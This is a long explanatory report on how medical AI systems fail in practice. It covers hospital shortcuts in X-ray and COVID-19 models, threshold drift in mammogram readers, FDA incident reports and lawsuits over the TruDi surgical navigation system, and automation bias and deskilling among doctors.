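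Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the tokens would probably not have solved the problem, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of about 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

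A model built for only one hospital can have a similar problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images was a portable X-ray taken on the wards or one taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours, so that air looked white. The researchers discovered this only when they checked the images by hand.

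### Changing the prevalence on purpose

Zech and colleagues tested whether a network that can recognise a hospital uses that information when it predicts pneumonia. They built five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. Overall prevalence was 5% in every cohort, and only the prevalence at each hospital varied. In the table, the values in the column for hospital alone come from applying the formula above to these prevalences.

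| Prevalence at NIH / Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Model, internal test | Model, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at each hospital in the training data, the model did equally well on internal test images and on images from Indiana. As the difference in pneumonia rates grew, the internal score rose, regardless of which hospital had the higher rate. A developer who chose among the five models by internal validation score would have picked the one that scored lowest in Indiana.

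The fall in the Indiana scores is much less certain than the rise in the internal scores. The Indiana scores again depend on 39 cases, and the confidence intervals for the balanced and most extreme cohorts overlap there. But the experiment is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut, because the team changed the prevalence while keeping the hospitals, cohort size and training method the same.

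The difference between 34.2% and 1.2% was partly due to labelling. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so more of them probably did have pneumonia. But the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted a case as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The "pneumonia" label therefore meant different things at different hospitals, much as hospitals and vendors define sepsis differently.

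Lasko and colleagues' defence of shortcuts partly applies here, since a patient on a ward where 41% of X-rays show pneumonia is more likely to have it. But the doctor already knows which ward the patient is on, and needs the model to provide information from the image that she does not already have.

### Models for COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, laboratory tests were scarce, and many researchers tried to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays instead. They had few images of infected patients, and they often took these from one set of sources and the images of uninfected people from an older collection. In that case, a and b in the formula above are both 1, so a program that recognises the source of an image has a perfect AUROC even if it detects no signs of the disease.

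DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this type to see what they had learned. Their positive images were 408 X-rays from an online repository, most cropped from figures in scientific publications. The negative images came from the same NIH collection that Zech and colleagues used. The models did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

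To check whether complex models were more prone to shortcuts, the team tested two simpler ones, which had the same gap. The gap also remained when the team counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The team made this check because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients might have had infections that did not show on an X-ray. Models trained on the Spanish images instead did well on Spanish images and badly on the first dataset, even though their positive and negative training images came from the same region.

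DeGrave and colleagues then took one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and swapped only the laterality markers, the small labels that show which side of the patient is which. The model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides them by about 280. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none changed the output as much. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the positive images tended to appear higher in the frame.

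The models probably used some real signs of disease too, since maps of the image regions that influenced their predictions sometimes included the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that these signs account for only a minority of the models' performance.

Cropping the image does not remove the shortcuts. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, cropped each X-ray to the lungs, which removed most labels and arrows in the corners. They trained their model to separate COVID-19 from other pneumonia, using German images for COVID-19 and American images for other pneumonia. Its AUROC was 1.00 on new images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. An AUROC below 0.5 can occur when a feature associated with COVID-19 in the training images is associated with other pneumonia in the new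 ones.

In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021), Harkness, Hall and colleagues took three models from influential publications and retrained them on COVIDx, then the most widely used public dataset. The models sorted X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia. Their accuracy was 86% to 88% on COVIDx test images but 22% to 45% on images from Leeds Teaching Hospitals in England. Of the 1,369 Leeds images, 611 were of patients with COVID-19, so a program that labelled every image "COVID-19" would also have been 45% accurate.

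The labels in COVIDx were part of the problem. One source supplied 4,305 of its pneumonia images, but only 264 of these were originally labelled as pneumonia. The rest showed other conditions that make the lungs look cloudy. Almost all the children in the dataset were in the non-COVID pneumonia group, so a model could rule out COVID-19 by recognising a child's chest.

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues searched for papers on models that diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after an initial screening, and reviewed the 62 that passed a quality check. They judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, biases or both.

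These studies all tested research models. They found that a high score on internal test data was a poor guide to performance at other hospitals, but none tracked a model in routine hospital use or measured harm to patients.

### Shortcuts that two hospitals share

External validation reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new site. Zech and colleagues mention portable X-ray machines as a shortcut that might still work there. In a hypothetical example, 80% of patients with pneumonia at each of two hospitals are too ill to leave their beds and have a portable X-ray, compared with 20% of the other patients. A model that detects only the portable machine would have an AUROC of (0.8 + 0.8)/2, or 0.80, at both hospitals, so the external validation would seem successful. In an emergency department where every patient has a portable X-ray, the same model would do no better than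 guessing.

Another such shortcut involves chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs in the NIH collection show a tube. A model that learns to find the tube will work at any hospital that treats the condition in the usual way, but it will miss patients who have not been treated yet. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar fault because it reacted to doctors' orders.

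DeGrave and colleagues found signs in their own data that shortcuts can carry over to new hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-ray beam had passed through the body, at hospitals that had supplied no training images. Both of their datasets also had the same difference in patients' positions between positive and negative images. Some of the performance that remained in the external test may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

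Testers can check for a shortcut only if they suspect it and the records contain the necessary information. In the invented example, calculating the AUROC separately for portable and fixed machines would give 0.5 in each group and reveal the fault. Public image collections often lack the information needed for such checks. Harkness and colleagues, for instance, could not properly check the effect of age because they did not have the patients' ages.

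### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

Images from a single hospital can also change. The clearest example involves Mia, a commercial mammogram reader with the CE mark, which indicates compliance with European Union rules. Researchers in Aberdeen ran it on stored images from 55,916 women screened in Scotland's Grampian region between 2016 and 2019. The vendor had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers' machines, including Grampian's manufacturer, but not on images from the particular machine Grampian used.

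Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and a score above the threshold means the woman should return for further tests. Its AUROC in Grampian was 0.95. But at the threshold the vendor had set in advance, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service recalled 5.0%.

The vendor then calculated a new threshold from a sample of Grampian's own examinations. When the researchers plotted Mia's recall rate over time, they saw it jump on a different date for each of four machines, matching the date of that machine's software upgrade. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. The version of Mia did not change. Because the jumps came on different dates, a sudden change in the women who attended is an unlikely explanation. The first human reader's recall rate stayed below 8% every month.

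Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women in the test set if it had used a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software, about 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after it. It would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found by screening, while the first human reader had flagged 261 and recalled 5.4% of the women. Mia could therefore still rank the examinations well, but a fixed threshold was of little use. A hospital that tested the product carefully and then upgraded its machines would have had no reason to expect the change. The researchers also warn that many screening centres could not reset the threshold themselves, because they could not gather enough cases or lack the expertise.

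The test used old images, so Mia did not affect any woman's care in Grampian. In live use, such a high recall rate could have caused many unnecessary examinations or led readers to ignore Mia.

### Imaging products in 2025 and 2026

A similar shift occurred in London with Google's mammogram system. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues first tested it on stored images from 115,973 women at five British screening services (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). Its sensitivity was 54%, against 44% for the first human reader, counting cancers that came to light only later. Its specificity was 94.3%, against the reader's 95.2%.

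The team then ran the system silently on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites in 2023, with a threshold based on images from 2016. In the first two weeks or so, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other. The first human readers there recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the stored images, though the new cases included only 73 cancers. After the team raised the threshold, the system's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the human readers recalled 4.7% at both services.

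The mammography machine may be part of the cause. On stored images, the system recalled 10.9% of women examined on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, but 6.3% of those examined on an older Hologic model. Grampian also used the Selenia Dimensions, and Mia's vendor had calibrated its product on the older model. Two unrelated systems therefore flagged more women than their developers expected on the same newer machine. This may be a coincidence, but a buyer with that machine should ask for results from it. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that a machine's settings affect the accuracy of radiologists as well as that of AI.

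Some hospitals now test a cleared product on their own patients before using it. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025) describes such a test of Transpara, an FDA-approved product, at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, where many patients have already had breast cancer. According to the vendor's benchmarks, Transpara should give more than 90% of cancers an elevated risk score. In a sample of 200 examinations in which radiologists had found cancer, it rated 73% as high risk and 19% as intermediate.

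If both levels count as elevated, the 92% total meets the benchmark, so the result is less damning than the article's title suggests. But the product both gave an elevated score and marked the right place in only about 80% of these examinations. Of the cancers the radiologists had missed, it rated 36% as high risk. The hospital chose equal numbers of examinations from four groups of patients, so the test does not show how many women the product would flag in an ordinary week.

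The evidence from live use is more favourable. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the results of PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women screened for breast cancer at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists used an AI product for 260,739 of the women. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the product and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women with it, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

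The radiologists in PRAIM, the German study, chose when to use the product, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that affected the result. MASAI, a Swedish trial, avoided this weakness by assigning women at random. Still, PRAIM is evidence that a product can help across many sites when radiologists make the final decision.

Any such result also goes out of date, because vendors regularly update cleared products, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* points out. A hospital may be running a newer version than the one studied, on machines whose software has also changed.

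### Larger and more varied training data

Training on more hospitals seems to help, though it does not remove the problem. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the joint model scored 0.815 at Indiana, while the single-hospital models scored 0.725 and 0.756. The joint model's internal score overstated its performance, but it was probably still the best of the three to use there. Ben Ahmed and colleagues improved their model's accuracy on two new sources by training it further on 80 images from each. They could not tell whether it had learned signs of disease or only the peculiarities of those sources.

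More detailed labels can also help. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, trained a model on 28,673 X-rays labeled only yes or no for each of nine conditions. For fractures, its AUROC was 0.93 on internal test images, but 0.51 and 0.55 on two outside collections. A second model, trained on boxes that radiologists drew around each abnormality, reached 0.67 and 0.78 on the same outside collections. It also used a different network design, so the boxes may not explain all of the improvement. Drawing boxes takes radiologists far longer than giving yes-or-no labels, and an AUROC of 0.67 is still poor.

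Newer network designs have made less difference, at least on one popular benchmark. Vangala and colleagues compared eight designs, including several from the 2020s, on children's X-rays. The designs' AUROCs differed by at most 0.08, about as much as the gap between two of Zech's hospitals.

Commercial and near-commercial systems for mammograms have ranked patients from new places much better than the early chest X-ray models did, with AUROCs of 0.95 in Grampian and 0.98 in London. This is probably in part because their developers had more images from more types of machine. But mammograms also follow a stricter routine than chest X-rays, and the systems differ in many other ways, so these figures don't show how much the extra data contributed. The systems' thresholds worked less well than their rankings. Until somebody adjusted the thresholds, both systems would have recalled more than twice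 as many women as the human readers.

Adding hospitals to the training data can create a shortcut if illness is more common at some than at others, because the model can predict illness by recognizing the hospital. Zech and colleagues avoided this without extra images by training a model on a balanced cohort, in which illness was equally common at each hospital. The model's AUROC was only 0.739, but it was almost the same in Indiana, so a hospital there would have known what performance to expect.

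## A surgical navigation system and the injury reports filed about it

The researchers who tested mammogram systems in Grampian and London knew which women had cancer, so they could count the systems' errors. Nobody counts the errors of most medical devices in daily use. Instead, hospitals, patients and manufacturers send regulators reports of individual incidents, which are much harder to interpret. A February 2026 Reuters article, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, described a large rise in such reports about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, after the company that sold it added machine learning.

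### What TruDi does

The sinuses are air-filled spaces in the skull. Some lie close to the brain and the carotid arteries, which supply it with blood. TruDi tracks the surgeon's instruments and shows where their tips are on a scan of the patient's head. The surgeon still moves the instruments and decides where they go.

Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that TruDi's software would use machine learning. According to the company, the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

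The system could mislead a surgeon in at least two ways. A tracking error could make it show the tip of the instrument a few millimetres from its true position. Even with accurate tracking, the machine learning component could mislabel the tissue beside the tip or plan a path too close to an artery. A surgeon who injures an artery may be unable to tell afterwards which of these errors occurred.

In bench tests, the tracking error for one of TruDi's instruments, a probe, averaged 0.43 mm, according to a summary by Innolitics, a medical-device software consultancy. The tests also gave 95% confidence that the typical error stayed within 2 mm throughout the system's working space. They measured only tracking, so they left out mistakes in matching the scan to a real patient's head and could not measure how well a program recognises anatomy.

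### The injuries and the lawsuits

TruDi had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent added machine learning to it. In those years, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received eight reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Reuters found at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after the change. The rate rose from roughly three reports a year to roughly 25.

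According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most cases, TruDi allegedly gave the surgeon wrong information about where an instrument was, which sounds more like a tracking error than a mistake in recognising anatomy. But tracking and anatomy recognition may depend on each other in ways the company's short description leaves out. In one case, the fluid that surrounds the brain reportedly leaked from the patient's nose. In another, the surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

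Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. In June 2022, Erin Ralph had an operation to widen the opening of a sinus by inflating a small balloon. She alleges that TruDi misdirected her surgeon and that the operation injured a carotid artery, which led to a blood clot and a stroke. Surgeons later removed a section of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough had the same type of operation on May 19, 2023, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528*, and had a stroke the same day. The same surgeon operated on both women.

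Fernihough also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the claims in either suit, and a court order keeps the material supporting Fernihough's claims from the public. Even if the figure is right, it means little unless one knows what the company measured, because finding a usable path in 80% of attempts is very different from correctly identifying the carotid artery in 80% of patients.

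Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury.

Ralph's lawyers also considered other explanations before she sued. Justice Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, records that she wanted to learn whether the cause was negligence by the surgeon or by the doctor who monitored her nerves during the operation, or a defect in the device. Her lawyer told the court that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery. Either a wrong position on the screen or the surgeon's misreading of a correct one could explain that. Walker and his colleagues ruled that Ralph could not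 question Acclarent under oath before filing a suit. They did not rule on whether the device was defective.

In the latest decision, on September 21, 2026, Texas's Fifth Court of Appeals rejected Acclarent's petition about redacted parts of documents in a lawsuit. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*, an Arabic article about medical AI in court, stresses that this was not a finding of fault either. The petition probably arose from Ralph's suit, because she sued in Dallas County, whose appeals go to that court. Internal documents could be better evidence than the FDA reports if they include the company's own tests of the software.

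### A software fault that led to a recall

The evidence for one fault in TruDi's software is much firmer. In September 2023 Acclarent told hospitals that version 2.3.1 could show the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists damage to the base of the skull, impaired vision and a leak of brain fluid among the possible results. The recall covered 141 units, and hospitals had to stop using the curette with the system until they installed version 2.3.2.

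The FDA gave the cause of the recall as a "software design change", so a change to TruDi's software did make it show an instrument in the wrong place. But the recall notice does not mention machine learning, and it concerns the curette, whereas the lawsuits are about balloon operations. The recall makes the patients' account more plausible but does not confirm it.

### What an incident report can establish

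The FDA keeps the reports in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and facilities that use devices must by law report certain events, while doctors, patients and consumers may report voluntarily, according to the FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview*. The FDA receives more than two million reports each year, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

A report can alert the FDA to a type of failure that nobody had noticed. But the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that the reports alone cannot establish how common an event is or what caused it. Many events go unreported, and some reports contain mistakes. There may be no confirmation that the device caused the event, and the FDA does not know how often people use each device. Several people may also report the same incident, so 100 reports about TruDi could describe fewer than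 100 incidents.

The dates in these reports are also unreliable. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) describes a BMJ study of reports from September 2019 to December 2022, which found that nearly 30% were late or had missing or invalid dates. Acclarent added machine learning during that period, so a few reports could be wrongly counted as coming before or after the change, but probably not enough to explain the rise from eight to 100.

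The number of reports equals the number of operations, times the share in which the device malfunctions, times the share of malfunctions that somebody reports. In an invented example, a device leads to 5 reports in one year and 40 in a later one. Any of the last four rows could explain the increase.

| | Operations | Malfunctions | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2,000 | 50 (2.5%) | 10% | 5 |
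| Later year, more use | 16,000 | 400 (2.5%) | 10% | 40 |
| Later year, more attention | 2,000 | 50 (2.5%) | 80% | 40 |
| Later year, more failures | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 10% | 40 |
| Later year, all three double | 4,000 | 200 (5%) | 20% | 40 |

If only use or attention has grown, the device is as reliable as before. In the last row, the device fails twice as often, which is serious, but anyone who looked only at the reports would think the problem had become eight times worse.

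The yearly number of reports about TruDi rose about ninefold. New features may have attracted more surgeons, and the recall and lawsuits may have prompted more people to file reports. Those changes would have to be large to explain the whole rise, so the rise is a good reason to investigate. But even if TruDi now fails more often, machine learning may not be responsible, because the company changed other parts of the software too. To find the cause, investigators would need the number of operations with each software version and a record of what the screen showed in the operations that went wrong. Asharq Al-Awsat recommends that hospitals keep such records, including how the medical team responded.

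Investigating a report can change what it appears to show. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors, which use AI to filter out false alerts, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one abnormal rhythm that the device had missed. It blamed some of the others on the way data was displayed or on confused users. Medtronic may be right, but it was judging its own product and declined to explain every incident in full.

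Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, and at least 115 of them mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. These counts are weak evidence about safety, even though they are small beside the two million reports filed each year, because some errors are hard to notice. A surgeon notices a bleeding artery, but if a program and a radiologist both miss a tumour on a scan, the cancer may be found a year later, and perhaps nobody will connect it with the program.

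### Clearance by comparison with an older device

The FDA requires clinical trials for new drugs, but it does not require tests on patients for most AI devices. TruDi is in Class II, the middle of three risk categories. Manufacturers of Class II devices usually apply through a route called 510(k), which requires them to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two devices must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. The FDA can ask for clinical data, but it often accepts laboratory tests.

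The FDA can clear a device based on a comparison with one it has already cleared. For example, Innolitics's copy of the FDA's records lists a sinus navigation device with magnetic tracking that was cleared by comparison with an older system, CARTO ENT. Another manufacturer could later compare its own product with the newer device. After several such comparisons, a device may differ greatly from the first one, even though each comparison covered only a small change.

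The FDA cleared TruDi by this route in January 2020 (FDA (2020)), before Acclarent announced the machine learning features, and cleared version 3 in July 2023, four weeks after receiving the application (FDA (2023)). The recall notice of September 2023 still lists the 2020 clearance for the faulty software. The AI features may still have had their own clearance, but manufacturers can change a cleared device without applying again if the change could not significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, and they initially make that judgement themselves. In the Texas case, Acclarent's lawyer offered Ralph's lawyer a sworn statement on whether the FDA had approved the addition of AI, but Walker's opinion does not include the answer.

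Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that makers of AI devices satisfy the rules by citing older devices without AI. He doubts that this ensures the new devices are safe and effective. His objection is strong for programs that recognise anatomy. Engineers can compare two tracking systems on a bench, but to test anatomy recognition they need scans of many patients, preferably from hospitals that supplied no training data. If the older device has no such program, there are no earlier results to compare with the new ones.

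The existing route also has arguments in its favor. If every change to a device needed a clinical trial, a correction like TruDi's version 2.3.2 could take years to reach hospitals, and surgeons would have to work with the faulty version or none. Some manufacturers also test their products on patients even though the law doesn't require it. A reasonable compromise might be to require tests on outside data whenever a manufacturer adds machine learning, but not when it makes small repairs.

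### Recalls and the FDA's capacity

In a letter to *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, according to Reuters. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

Early recalls may mean that testing before sale was too weak to find faults that users soon found. But the AI devices are also newer on average. The FDA has authorised at least 1,357 of them, twice as many as it had by the end of 2022, and a device on sale for only a year cannot have had a late recall. Unless the comparison allows for this, AI devices would seem to have more early recalls even if they were no less reliable. A recall can also be just a software update, as with TruDi's curette, and many such updates do not follow an injury.

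Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency is struggling to keep up with applications. Its main unit for assessing the safety of medical AI had about 40 scientists in early 2025, and about 15 of them lost their jobs or left during the Trump administration's staff cuts. Its scientists had tried to make devices' models fail, tested them in various clinical situations and checked whether their performance declined over time. Two former employees said that some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled since the cuts.

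Andrew Nixon, a spokesperson for the health department, which includes the FDA, replied that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting specialists. Both statements could be true, but Everhart objects to the standards themselves. A fully staffed agency that applied them rigorously could still clear an AI device that nobody had tested on patients.

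## Doctors who followed wrong advice from an AI tool

A surgeon who uses TruDi decides where to move the instrument, and most other medical AI tools also leave the decision to a doctor. A test of the tool alone therefore cannot show how accurate a doctor will be when she uses it. That depends on how often the tool leads her to correct an error or to abandon a correct judgement.

### How an accurate tool can fail to help

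In an invented example, a doctor reads 100 scans without help and gets 80 right. A tool gets 90 of the same scans right. It is right on 16 of the 20 scans she gets wrong, but wrong on 6 of the 80 she gets right. Her score with the tool is 80, plus the number of errors she corrects, minus the number of correct judgements she gives up.

| How she uses the tool | Errors corrected (of 16) | Correct judgements given up (of 6) | Scans right |
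|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts its advice only when it is right | 16 | 0 | 96 |
| Always accepts its advice | 16 | 6 | 90 |
| Rejects most good advice and accepts most bad advice | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| Does so even more often | 2 | 5 | 77 |

The tool is 90% accurate in every row, but the doctor in the last row would do better without it. The same calculation applies to a patient who consults a chatbot or a programmer who uses a coding assistant.

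In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with their usual reference sources and others with the language model GPT-4 as well. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −4 to 8 points. Access to GPT-4 may have helped a little, but not enough to bring the physicians close to the model's own score. The trial did not measure why, but the physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

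Doctors also reject correct advice from AI tools. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looked for disease in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. AI advice increased the number of correct choices, especially among non-experts, but examiners disregarded correct advice in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were particularly reluctant to accept it.

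### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's advice even when it is wrong, is hard to study with a good tool because the tool rarely makes mistakes, so researchers plant errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. The supposed system suggested a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

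The first two columns of figures below show the team's results. The last two apply them to a tool that is wrong 30% of the time, as in the experiment, and to one that is wrong 5% of the time.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall, if 30% are wrong | Overall, if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 77% |
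| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 78% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 80% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category more than half the time when the AI tool's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than their more experienced colleagues to follow a suggestion that made the mammogram look more suspicious than it was. In practice, such errors could lead to unnecessary examinations.

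If a tool were wrong 5% of the time, the three groups would differ by less than four percentage points in overall accuracy. A hospital that monitored only average accuracy could easily miss the problem, even though its least experienced radiologists would misjudge about four in five of the mammograms the tool got wrong. This calculation assumes that radiologists would respond to rare errors as they did to frequent ones. They might trust a more reliable tool more and catch fewer of its errors.

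The readings in the experiment had no consequences for patients, so the radiologists may have taken less care than usual. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how they would have done alone. Some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may simply have been difficult. The radiologists also misrated about a fifth of the mammograms that came with correct suggestions, so they were not just copying the system.

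Two smaller studies compared the same readers with and without AI. In one, an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British readers read 60 mammograms both ways. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark to mean that nothing was wrong. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the study does not show how many cancers readers would miss in ordinary screening.

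*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested the effect of false alarms instead. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Experience therefore protected readers fully in this study but only partly in the mammogram experiment, though 30 readings per group is too few to be sure.

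Doctors may respond similarly to bad advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about as much in both cases. Replacing an AI tool with a colleague's second opinion would not necessarily avoid the problem.

### Physicians with training in AI

Teaching doctors about the weaknesses of AI might make them more cautious. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and his colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had such training, a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They reported it in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult suggestions from the language model GPT-4o. One group's suggestions contained no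 errors. For the other group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

The physicians offered the faulty suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The average difference between the groups therefore probably understates the effect on physicians who read a wrong suggestion.

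A 20-hour course was not enough to protect these physicians. But the trial does not show that training is useless, because it included no untrained physicians, who might have done even worse. It also had no group without access to the model, so some of the difference between the groups may be due to correct advice helping one group rather than errors harming the other. This distinction matters to a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool, because only the harm would make its doctors worse than they are now.

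### Colonoscopies without AI after months of using it

The experiments so far measured what doctors do while they can see the AI tool's advice. Regular use might also change how well they work without the tool. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist looks inside the bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

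Most evidence suggests that the software helps while it is on. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, the software raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, mainly because endoscopists found more small adenomas. A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the American veterans' health system found higher detection with AI among endoscopists of every skill level (Calafiore, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, 2026). But a randomised trial at private practices in Germany found similar detection rates with and without AI (ReachMD, *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial*, 2026). The doctors in that trial were experienced, so they may have had less to gain.

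At the end of 2021, four Polish centres joined a trial in which AI software came on automatically for colonoscopies on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when the endoscopists were still getting used to the software. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

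| | Before, without AI | After, without AI | After, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With at least one adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas as before, 0.063 per examination compared with 0.062, so the drop seems to have been mostly in less dangerous adenomas.

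The study was observational, and something other than AI may have caused the drop. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of the later patients were men, who have more. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both factors and still found a drop, but they split patients by age only into under 60 and over, and they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

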